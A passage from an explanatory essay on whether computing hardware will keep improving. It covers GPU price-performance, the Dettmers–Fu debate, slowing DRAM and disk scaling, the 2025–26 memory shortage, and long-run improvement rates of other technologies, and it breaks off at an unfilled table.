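Low utilisation would not affect the growth rate if it stayed constant, but peak speed sometimes rises faster than real speed. The A100's 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the V100's. After correcting Nvidia's benchmarks for differences in how it ran them, Dettmers found that the A100 was 1.7 times as fast as the V100 on a translation model and about 1.45 times as fast on two image-recognition models. Its memory bandwidth was also only 1.7 times the V100's. Rated speed per dollar therefore probably overstates what developers gained.

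### Dettmers and Fu on whether GPUs are nearly finished

In December 2025, Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that significant progress in GPUs is over. He wrote that they "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that Nvidia has since added features that can each be added only once, including 16-bit numbers, matrix units, faster memory, a unit for moving data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He thinks 4 bits is about as short as is useful. Beyond that, designers can save memory only by making the arithmetic less efficient, or make the arithmetic more efficient only by using more memory.

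Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel across the chip, and a larger memory is slower because its contents are farther away. Designers could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough. According to Dettmers, the remaining improvements are better memory, cheaper packaging and better ways of connecting chips within a rack. He expected the gains from racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

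Dettmers had made a similar forecast around 2020, while still a doctoral student. In a comment on LessWrong, he listed barriers such as the size of atoms, the removal of heat and the speed of light, and expected computing to reach them all "within a couple of years". He thought that "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" were realistic and anything more was wishful thinking. He did not say how to measure capability, so the forecast is hard to score. If he meant the speed of a single chip, the gain is still below his hundredfold limit, since 16-bit speed has risen about eightfold from the A100 to the B200. But the barriers did not stop progress within a couple of years.

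Epoch AI's prices imply that performance per dollar rose roughly ninefold from the P100 in 2016 to the A100 in 2020, and roughly fourfold from the A100 to the GB300 in 2025. The doubling time lengthened from about 1.3 years to about 2.5. Without the GB300's extra 4-bit speed, the gain since 2020 is about two and a half times, and the doubling time is nearly four years. Dettmers is right that progress slowed after matrix units arrived and about the kind of improvement that followed, but wrong that performance per cost stopped rising in 2018. In 2025, the year he wrote, the average dollar bought 91 percent more computing power than in 2024.

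Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his main point is that developers waste most of their computing power. Leading training runs reach about 20 percent utilisation, and chips running finished models are often below 10 percent. Fu expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to yield roughly another tenfold gain.

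Doubling utilisation to 40 percent would double a chip's real speed, and training with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers could triple it on a B300. Together, these changes could make training six times as fast without a new chip. SemiAnalysis reports that programmers made an AMD chip run one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models 110 times as fast in 26 days. But they started from a first working version, so the gain is better evidence of how slow new software can be than of how much faster mature software could become.

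The spare capacity Fu points to is also limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent would give a fivefold gain, little more than two doublings, and nobody expects perfect utilisation. So his reply does not refute Dettmers's claim about hardware. In their debate on the MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers likewise emphasised the overhead of moving data, and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. Both can be right for the next few years. Over several decades, Dettmers's objection matters more, because better software can use up the spare capacity only once.

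Fu adds that AI models lag behind hardware. The models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips could do. Events have since gone as he expected. In September 2026, Huang said that OpenAI had trained its Astra model on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). This is evidence that total computing power has grown, but not that price-performance has improved.

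### The chips of late 2026

Nvidia's next generation of AI chips, Vera Rubin, is now on sale. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, says that Google, Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies are already running Vera Rubin racks, and that Nvidia has never increased production of a new product so quickly. Vera Rubin sales reached $20 billion in the first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

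*NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a tenfold gain for Rubin over the GB200 generation, from 80,000 to 800,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second at the same power. This figure measures how fast whole systems run a finished model, so it includes improvements in memory, networking and software. It doesn't account for differences in price.

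The Rubin GPU, whose specifications Nvidia announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors. That is 1.6 times as many as a B200, whereas two years of Moore's Law would have doubled the number. Its 4-bit speed for training is about 3.5 times the B200's. Once again, most of the improvement comes from doing more arithmetic on short numbers with each transistor.

Rubin's place on the recent price-performance trend depends on what buyers pay. The trend of 49 percent a year implies that performance per dollar should rise 2.2-fold in the two years after the GB200. With 3.5 times the speed, a Rubin GPU would stay on that trend if it cost up to about 1.6 times as much, after inflation. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year 2028, which could bring the price closer to that limit.

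The timing of Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, is also uncertain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, describes rumours that it had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Huang said the company's plans were intact but did not address the rumours. If each generation doubles performance per dollar, taking three years per generation instead of two cuts growth from 41 percent a year to 26 percent.

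## Memory and storage

A processor can work only on the numbers that memory delivers to it. In most computers the main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which sits on separate chips and loses its contents when the power goes off. Disks and flash drives keep data permanently but are much slower. The amount of DRAM or disk storage that a dollar bought used to double in less than two years, but progress in both slowed sharply around 2010. Processors have improved faster than either since then.

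### Why processors wait for memory

Memory has a capacity, the amount of data it holds, and a bandwidth, the number of bytes (groups of eight bits) it can deliver each second. Bandwidth limits how fast a processor can run a program:

highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and in the simplest case the chip reads every number in the model from memory for each token. Suppose the model has 30 billion 16-bit numbers, which take up 60 billion bytes, and the chip does 1,000 trillion operations and reads 3 trillion bytes a second, roughly like an H100. Reading the model takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per number, takes 0.06 milliseconds. The chip therefore writes at most 50 tokens a second, and making its arithmetic units twice as fast would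 gain almost nothing because they are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Slow memory holds back some AI work much more than the rest. It matters less when a model reads the user's question. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the chip processes all the question's tokens together, so it uses each number it fetches in many operations. Training works in a similar way.

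Memory capacity matters because a model too large for one chip's memory has to run on several chips, which then spend time exchanging data.

### Why a DRAM cell is hard to shrink

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, and a single transistor lets the charge in and out. Robert Dennard, for whom Dennard scaling is named, invented this cell at IBM in 1967. A full capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons, according to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024). The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

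To read a cell, the chip connects the cell's capacitor to a long wire that serves many cells. The wire has about five times the capacitance of the cell, so the charge spreads out and changes the voltage only slightly. An amplifier at the end of the wire has to detect this change. In a processor, each stage of a circuit restores the signal to full strength, but a memory cell's signal depends on the charge in its capacitor, so a smaller capacitor gives a weaker signal.

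As capacitors became narrower, manufacturers made them taller so that they could still hold enough charge. A modern capacitor is about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, and etching such deep, narrow holes is expensive. Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Future of Memory* that newer processes make the cells smaller but not cheaper.

There is also little room left to make the layout more compact. A cell has taken up an area of 6F² since 2007, where F is the width of the smallest feature a process can print, and a flat one-bit cell can't be smaller than 4F². Moving to 4F² would fit at most 50 percent more cells in the same area, a little over half a doubling. TrendForce's *SK hynix Charts DRAM Roadmap* (2025) describes the Korean manufacturer's plan to make this move and then build cells in layers. Layers could raise density much further, but nobody yet knows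 what they will cost.

### DRAM prices since 1957

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* analyses two sets of prices, both adjusted for inflation. In the longer set, which John McCallum collected, the price of a gigabyte fell by 36 percent a year from 1957 to 2018, so the memory a dollar bought doubled every 1.5 years. The earliest prices are for older kinds of memory, since DRAM did not yet exist. From 2010 the price fell by only 15 percent a year, so doubling took 4.3 years. The other set begins in 1991 and shows a similar slowdown, with prices falling by 33 percent a year overall but by only 12 percent a year from 2010. This set may not be independent of the first, because AI Impacts could not establish where its data came from.

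Other estimates for the recent period vary widely. Dayo and colleagues describe the cost per byte as flat for more than a decade, while *The Memory Wall* reports that prices fell tenfold in a decade, half as fast as before. DRAM prices swing so much that the choice of first and last year can change the result. One common type of chip went from about $3 per gigabyte to nearly $5 and back within eight years.

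Technical measures avoid this problem, and they also show a slowdown. Ma and Patterson report that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but that quadrupling the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten. The delay before a chip delivers data has barely changed. Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 58 data sheets in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* and found that one of the main delays shrank by 2.7 percent a year before 2000 and by 0.8 percent a year afterwards, a rate at which it takes about 85 years to halve.

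### Kryder's law

A hard disk stores bits as tiny magnetised areas on a spinning platter. Between 1956 and 2005, the number of bits per square inch rose 50-million-fold, from 2,000 to 100 billion, doubling every 1.9 years on average. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* compared this gain favourably with Moore's Law. The article, named after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, gave its name to the claim that disk density doubles about every two years.

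The growth rate varied over time. Grochowski (2003), writing at IBM, put it at one doubling a year and linked its main changes to new technologies. Prices fell even faster than the long-run density figure suggests. The online backup company Backblaze cites a fall from over $1 million per gigabyte in 1981 to less than five cents in 2011, which means prices halved every 1.2 years.

In 2009 Kryder projected that if storage density kept growing by 40 percent a year, a 40-terabyte disk would cost about $40 in 2020, or $1 per terabyte. The average price in 2025 was still about $15 per terabyte, according to *Data Storage Trends*, an IBM review (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026). From 2012 to 2025 density grew by 8.5 percent a year and the price fell by 13 percent a year. The price fell faster than density rose partly because manufacturers packed more platters into each drive.

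| Measure | Doubling time in the long run | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM per dollar, McCallum's prices | 1.5 years (1957–2018) | 4.3 years (from 2010) |
| DRAM per dollar, second set | 1.7 years (1991–2019) | 5.4 years (from 2010) |
| Disk capacity per dollar | 1.2 years (1981–2011) | 5 years (2012–2025) |
| Disk density | 1.9 years (1956–2005) | 8.5 years (2012–2025) |

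The long-run DRAM figures include the slow years, so the change was slightly sharper than the table shows.

The main technical obstacle was heat. Each bit covers a number of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip them and erase the data. More stable materials exist, but they are harder to write on. The industry therefore developed heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly heats the spot being written. HAMR arrived well over a decade late. Seagate began shipping the drives in quantity only in early 2025, after more than 25 years of work and 14 years after a laboratory demonstration, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

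Disk makers were also short of money as sales of disks for personal devices shrank. The market research firm TRENDFOCUS reports that they cut development budgets and staff and dropped riskier projects. Floods in Thailand in late 2011 temporarily shut factories and kept disk prices higher until 2013, but that can't explain why density was still growing slowly ten years later.

Meanwhile, flash memory's density grew by 31 percent a year from 2012 to 2025, largely because manufacturers stacked the cells in layers, and its price fell by 17 percent a year. But flash still cost about $70 per terabyte, nearly five times as much as disk, so it has not restored the old trend for buyers who want the most storage for their money.

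If the slower rates lasted for 50 years, disk capacity per dollar would still rise about 1,000-fold, and DRAM per dollar between 600- and 3,400-fold.

### Memory on AI chips

Datacenter GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM in which chips are stacked beside the processor, with more than a thousand connections per stack. When Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016, the highest memory bandwidth of its GPUs more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second, although the new GPU held half as much data as the largest earlier one.

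Buyers got much of this improvement by paying more for each GPU. Across all of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar rose by 9 percent a year and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8 percent, so they doubled about every eight and nine years, respectively. For the fastest GPU of each year, both rose by less than 6 percent a year. Over the 18 years, memory per dollar across all the GPUs grew about 4.7-fold and bandwidth per dollar 3.9-fold, while 16-bit speed per dollar grew 470-fold.

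These figures are for whole GPUs, but HBM itself has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make, while the price of an older, standard type of DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, disk and flash suppliers were raising prices as AI companies bought more storage (DSHR's Blog, *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, 2025). DRAM prices then rose much further. Makers' DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per bit had therefore risen about 4.5-fold, enough to undo roughly a decade of price falls at the rates seen since 2010.

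Memory prices surged because of a shortage, not because the technology got worse. Factories shipped slightly more memory than the year before, and memory had not become 4.5 times as expensive to make. Ma and Patterson also attribute the surge to unexpected demand and expect the earlier price trends to hold in the long term.

Slow technical progress does make shortages worse. When density doubled every 18 months, manufacturers could soon get far more memory from the same factories. Now they mostly have to build new factories to increase output. *The Memory Wall* estimates that HBM takes about twice as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, which adds to the problem.

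DRAM prices were still rising in late 2026. In November, the research firm TrendForce forecast that they would rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, but only zero to 5 percent a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Industry sources in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM over the next two or three quarters.

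### When half the system improves slowly

Suppose that half of a system's cost is logic, which halves in cost every two years, and half is memory, which halves every nine. If the system always needs the same amount of each, its cost after t years, as a share of the original, is

cost = ½ × 2^(−t/2) + ½ × 2^(−t/9)

After 18 years, the cost of logic has halved nine times, to 1/512 of its original level, and the cost of memory has halved twice, to 1/4. If each began as half the cost of the system, the system now costs 1/1,024 + 1/8, or about 0.126, of what it did at the start, which makes it only about eight times cheaper.

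| Years | Logic alone | Memory alone | Whole system | Memory's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23 times cheaper | 2 times | 3.7 times | 92% |
| 18 | 512 times | 4 times | 7.9 times | 99% |
| 36 | 262,000 times | 16 times | 32 times | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 34 million times | 47 times | 94 times | Over 99.9% |

Even if logic were free, the system would be only eight times cheaper after 18 years. As in Amdahl's law, the part that improves slowly soon accounts for nearly all of the cost. Starting with memory as a smaller share of the cost helps, but only by a fixed factor. If memory were 10 percent of the original cost, the system would be 37 times cheaper after 18 years, and from then on its cost would still halve about every nine years.

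Memory's starting share of the system's cost is realistic, since DRAM could make up half the cost of an ordinary server even in 2024, before the shortage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, though shortage prices inflate both figures. The nine-year halving time for memory's cost matches the trend in bandwidth per dollar on GPUs but is pessimistic for ordinary DRAM. With a five-year halving time, the system would be about 24 times cheaper after 18 years.

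### Using less memory for each calculation

The calculation assumes a fixed mix of logic and memory, but designers can respond to expensive memory by using less of it. Over 18 years, logic gets 512 times cheaper and memory only four times, so designers would have to cut the memory needed for each calculation 128-fold to keep memory at half the system's cost. The whole system would then be 512 times cheaper.

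The 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs per unit of memory bandwidth rose by 32.5 percent a year, or about 160-fold in the 18 years from 2007. To keep a new GPU busy, a program therefore has to do about 160 times as many operations on each byte it fetches as it did in 2007, and only some programs can.

Matrix multiplication suits such chips well. Suppose both matrices are n by n, and the chip computes the result in b-by-b blocks. Each block takes b²n multiplications but only 2bn numbers from the original matrices, so the chip does b/2 multiplications for every number it fetches. The chip has to hold each block in its own memory, so doubling b halves the total fetching but quadruples the on-chip memory needed. Another 128-fold cut in fetching would take about 16,000 times as much on-chip memory.

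On-chip memory, or SRAM, is unlikely to grow much. It costs at least 100 times as much per byte as DRAM, and its cells have stopped shrinking. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add DRAM.

Stacking has brought a more lasting gain. The bandwidth of one HBM stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, from 128 to 2,048 gigabytes a second. Shorter connections also save energy. Dayo and colleagues estimate that moving a bit to or from HBM takes about a fifth of the energy needed for DRAM on a circuit board. Ma and Patterson suggest placing processors directly under the memory, which could cut power use by another factor of two or three but would make the stack harder to cool. They also propose stacking flash like HBM, which would give about ten times the capacity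 at a similar read speed. Flash responds slowly and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a trained model's weights better than data that changes constantly.

Compression helps with both capacity and bandwidth. Storing a model in 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers lets the same memory hold four times as many numbers and deliver them four times as fast, but their size can be halved at most twice more, to 1 bit.

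Software can also share each fetch among many users. The chip in the chatbot example could write about 330 answers at once in nearly the time it takes to write one, because it reads the model once for all of them. But it must also store and read working data for every conversation, and that data grows with the length of the text. Longer conversations and larger models have therefore offset some of the savings.

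Memory is still a bottleneck in recent AI chips. *The Memory Wall* estimates that HBM made up at least half of the H100's manufacturing cost and at least 60 percent for the Blackwell generation two years later. The fixed-mix calculation gives 63 percent after two years. The mix of memory and computing speed did stay nearly the same, as the B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory and 2.5 times its 16-bit speed.

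## What other technologies did over a century

Processors, memory and disks improved at different rates, even though they share buyers and many manufacturing methods. Improvement rates vary far more among technologies outside computing, some of which have records several times as long as the transistor's. Those technologies are the best available evidence on how long improvement usually lasts and what ends it.

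### Artificial light

*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) traced the cost of light back to Babylonian times, an approach Nordhaus later applied to computing. Light is easy to compare over long periods because a lumen, the unit of visible light, is the same from a candle or a bulb. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood, then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the light from both with a light meter. He calculated how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb gives in under an hour. The figures below come from Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now*.

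| Date | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours | Time to halve since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age | 58 | |
| 1800 | 5.4 | Thousands of years |
| 1900 | 0.22 | 22 years |
| 1992 | 0.00012 | 8.5 years |

Between 1800 and 1992, the amount of light an hour's work could buy rose 45,000-fold, doubling about every 12 years. Nordhaus writes, in a passage quoted by AIER, an American economic research institute, that lamps themselves became only about 900 times as efficient. That is an improvement of 3.5 percent a year, which doubles efficiency every 20 years. The remaining factor of 50 must have come mostly from wages rising faster than the price of fuel and lamps. From Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early nineteenth century, efficiency rose by only 0.04 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years.

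The inflation-adjusted price of light in the United Kingdom fell 16,000-fold between the 1300s and 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. Part of that fall came from people switching to cheaper kinds of lighting. Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) weights the price of each kind by its share of use, so the average falls when people switch, even if no lamp has improved.

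Each kind of lamp improved for a while, and then another replaced it. British candles improved from about 0.03 lumens per watt in 1700 to 0.08 in 1900. Gas lamps started at 0.07 in 1800, hardly better than candles, but reached 0.88 by 1950. An electric filament bulb already gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, three times the 1950 figure for gas. Filament bulbs improved only about fivefold over the next century. Compact fluorescent lamps then reached 68, and LEDs went further.

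Lamps are now near a physical limit. The US Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) puts the theoretical limit for LEDs at 325 lumens per watt, and the practical limit for the usual design at 255. LEDs on sale average about 100, roughly twice the 2015 average, and the best reach 230, according to the IEA's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026). The average LED could therefore improve by a factor of about 3.3 before reaching the theoretical limit, and the best by about 1.4. Even at the historical rate of 3.5 percent a year, the average LED would reach that limit in 34 years. After that, light could become cheaper only through cheaper electricity or cheaper lamps.

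### Heat engines

A heat engine's efficiency is the share of its fuel's energy that it turns into useful work. Most of the early figures below come from Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*.

| Engine | Date | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | 0.5% |
| Watt's steam engine | 1769 | 2–3% |
| Best steam engines | Early 1900s | 25% |
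| Petrol engines | 1950s | About 30% |
| Gas turbines | 2000 | Over 40% |
| Gas and steam turbines combined | 2024 | 64% |

Efficiency rose 128-fold in 312 years, which is seven doublings, or one every 45 years on average. The doublings slowed over time, taking about 25 years each up to Watt, 40 years each from Watt to the best steam engines, and 85 years each since then.

Many of the gains came from new designs, but engineers also improved old designs. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Watt Steam Engine*, John Smeaton doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, just before Watt's design overtook it. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes the later improvements to steam engines as incremental and less dramatic than Watt's, but over more than a century they added up to a factor of ten, twice the gain from Newcomen to Watt.

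Today's most efficient power stations burn gas in one turbine and use the exhaust heat to make steam for another. GE announced a record efficiency of 63.08 percent in 2018, and Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists 64.18 percent at Keadby in England in 2024. In six years, the leading manufacturers raised the record by 1.1 percentage points, a relative gain of less than 2 percent.

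The reason is thermodynamic. An engine that takes in heat at one temperature and releases it at a lower one cannot be more efficient than

1 − (lower temperature / higher temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For heat supplied at 1,600 °C and released at 15 °C, the limit is 1 − 288/1,873, or about 85 percent. Even a perfect engine working between those temperatures would be only a third better than the one at Keadby. Hotter engines have a higher limit, but no engine can pass 100 percent.

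### Airliners

Airliners cruised at around 160 kilometres an hour in the late 1920s and around 300 in the mid-1930s, when the DC-3 entered service. The Boeing 707, which began flying passengers in 1958, cruised at around 900, more than five times as fast as airliners 30 years earlier. Most jets today cruise at about the same speed as the 707. If speed had kept doubling every 13 years or so, airliners would now fly at over 30,000 kilometres an hour.

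Part of the obstacle was physical. Near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres an hour at cruising height, shock waves form and drag rises steeply. Engineers could overcome this, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets, and the noise of its shock waves kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only two airlines operated it, with 14 aircraft between them.

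Airliners stopped getting faster because too few passengers would pay for the extra speed. Manufacturers worked on fuel use, range and noise instead. Faster airliners, like higher processor clock speeds, were possible but cost too much.

### Solar modules

Solar modules have improved faster than lamps, engines or airliners. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell about 2,330-fold in 57 years, halving about every five years.

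The price fell unevenly. Since 1980 it has dropped by about 10 percent a year, halving every seven years. It must therefore have fallen much faster in the decades before 1980, when the industry was tiny and satellites were among its main customers. Prices rose for several years in the 2000s as materials became more expensive, then fell steeply again. By 2024 Chinese factories, which had more capacity than they could use, were selling modules for around ten cents a watt.

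Better conversion of sunlight explains little of this. The first practical silicon cells, in 1954, converted about 6 percent of sunlight into electricity, and typical modules in 2013 converted about 15 percent, a 2.5-fold gain. Cheaper manufacturing has to account for the remaining factor of about 900. Conversion efficiency has a ceiling, as in heat engines, but the cost of making a module can keep falling even when efficiency barely improves.

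Buyers of solar power have saved less than the fall in module prices suggests. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of an installation have fallen more slowly, so they make up a growing share of the total, as memory does in a computer.

### Does cost fall with time or with production?

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. Under what is now called Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production, the total number ever made, cuts the cost by the same percentage:

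cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w controls how quickly cost falls. Wright studied only fixed designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Later researchers extended the law to whole technologies, including new designs.

The main alternative is an exponential trend, in which cost falls at a constant yearly rate, r, however much is produced.

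In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past date, they fitted every rule to the earlier data alone and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, but the exponential trend came close. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it from the comparison.

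The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, it doubles at regular intervals, so a cost that falls with every doubling also falls steadily over time, and w equals r/g. Nagy and colleagues found this relation in nearly all their data. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

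The exponential trend and Wright's law give very different forecasts once production stops growing. Solar production was doubling about every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote, and at a 10 percent annual fall in cost, each doubling cut the cost by about 26 percent. If yearly output had then stayed constant, modules would still have become about 150 times cheaper after 50 years under the exponential trend. Under Wright's law, they would have become only three times cheaper, because cumulative production would have grown only 12.5-fold.

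The difference between the exponential trend and Wright's law matters for Harris's argument that people just need to keep going. Chips would keep improving as the years pass if the exponential trend is right, but under Wright's law, making the same number every year would bring smaller and smaller gains. The historical data hardly distinguish the two because production rarely stopped growing.

LEDs provide some support for Wright's law. Researchers from Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Harvard found that larger-scale manufacturing did more than laboratory research to improve them between 2003 and 2020, according to Inside Lighting's *Six Core Insights from the LED Revolution* (2025). But lower prices also increase manufacturing, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

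### How fast most technologies improve

Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many technologies. They disagree with Bill Gates, who once remarked that such improvement is rare and that computers had spoiled people into expecting it. Computing does improve much faster than most technologies, and Farmer and Lafond's estimates for 53 improving technologies show by how much. The rates below are logarithmic, and the last column assumes that each rate lasts.

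| Technology | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve | Gain in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 20 | 58% | 1.2 years | 4 trillion |
| Transistors | 38 | 50% | 1.4 years | 72 billion |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 36% | 1.9 years | 66 million |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years | 150 |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% | 9 years | 55 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 years | 7 |
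| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years | 2.7 |

Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 12 percent a year: hard disks, transistors, laser diodes, DRAM and DNA sequencing. None of the other 48 would become a thousand times cheaper in 50 years at its measured rate. If computing slowed to the pace of an ordinary technology, it would improve by a factor in the tens or low hundreds over the same period.

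### A 50-year forecast with its margin of error

Farmer and Lafond treat improvement as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually bad year the forecast starts from the higher cost, with no expected return to the old trend line.

A forecast can therefore go wrong in two ways. Shocks accumulate, and the past data may give a misleading estimate of the drift. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, n is the number of years of past data and T is the number of years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is

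K² × (T + T²/n)

The first term comes from the shocks. The second comes from the uncertain drift and grows with the square of T, so it dominates in long forecasts. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond's correction for this nearly doubles the variance.

They checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, and the errors grew about as predicted. Technologies that improved faster did so less regularly. On their fitted line, K, which measures this irregularity, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement.

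Suppose computing's price-performance has doubled every two years for 40 years. The rate is then 0.35 and K is about 0.28. For a forecast 50 years ahead, T + T²/n is 50 + 62.5, or 112.5, and the correction for runs raises this to about 210. Multiplying by K² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.1. A 95 percent range extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 1/3,200 of the central forecast to 3,200 times it.

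The table gives the results, along with those for a doubling time of seven years, the pace that imec's roadmap implies for transistor density.

| Years ahead | Two-year doubling | 95% range | Seven-year doubling | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 2.3 to 450 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| 25 | 5,800 | 46 to 720,000 | 12 | 2.4 to 60 |
| 50 | 34 million | 11,000 to 110 billion | 141 | 9 to 2,100 |

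With a two-year doubling time, the model forecasts a 34-million-fold gain after 50 years, but the top of the range is ten million times the bottom, so the exact figure is almost meaningless. Even the bottom of the range is an 11,000-fold gain, though, so on this model we can be fairly confident of a large increase. We can't be that confident if the doubling time is seven years, because the gain might be only ninefold.

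The slowdowns in memory and disks are a useful check on these ranges. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for DRAM, a forecast from 2010 would have put the gain by 2018 at about 37-fold, with a range of 1.6 to 820. The actual gain was about 3.7-fold, a tenth of the central forecast but well inside the range. For disks, a forecast from 2012 would have put the gain in capacity per dollar by 2025 at about 1,900-fold, with 36-fold at the bottom of the range. The actual gain was sixfold, below the range.

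The real uncertainty over 50 years is probably larger than the formula gives, mostly in the direction of slower improvement. The model sets no limit on improvement and assumes that its average rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond found that beyond about 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast.

### Which technologies have long records

People keep price records of products that sell, and products that sell for decades have usually improved. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, which excludes technologies that failed early. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data on them was available. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant.

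Dropping the technologies that did not clearly improve made sense for a study of how improving technologies behave, but it removes some of the best evidence that improvement is not automatic. Nuclear electricity became more expensive. Crude oil, petrol and maize showed no clear trend. Coal, which has a much longer record, costs about the same as it did in 1890 after inflation. An estimate of how often technologies improve, rather than how fast the improving ones do, has to include these cases.

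A fairer test would list promising technologies in advance and see what became of them. Magazines make such lists when they pick future breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study of the picks in MIT's *Technology Review*, judges that they were poor forecasts, probably because the magazine put too much weight on new science and too little on components that were already improving quickly. This supports trusting an established trend over a laboratory result, but it is discouraging if an unproven technology has to replace the silicon chip.

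Focusing on computing also introduces selection bias. People ask whether it will keep multiplying because it has been among the fastest improvers on record, and the fastest members of any group tend to look less exceptional later. Hard disks and DRAM were also among the five fastest technologies in Farmer and Lafond's list, and both have since slowed sharply.

### What makes computing different

Lamps, engines and airliners all started much closer to their limits than computing did.

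| Technology | Starting point | Limit | Headroom at the start | Headroom now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
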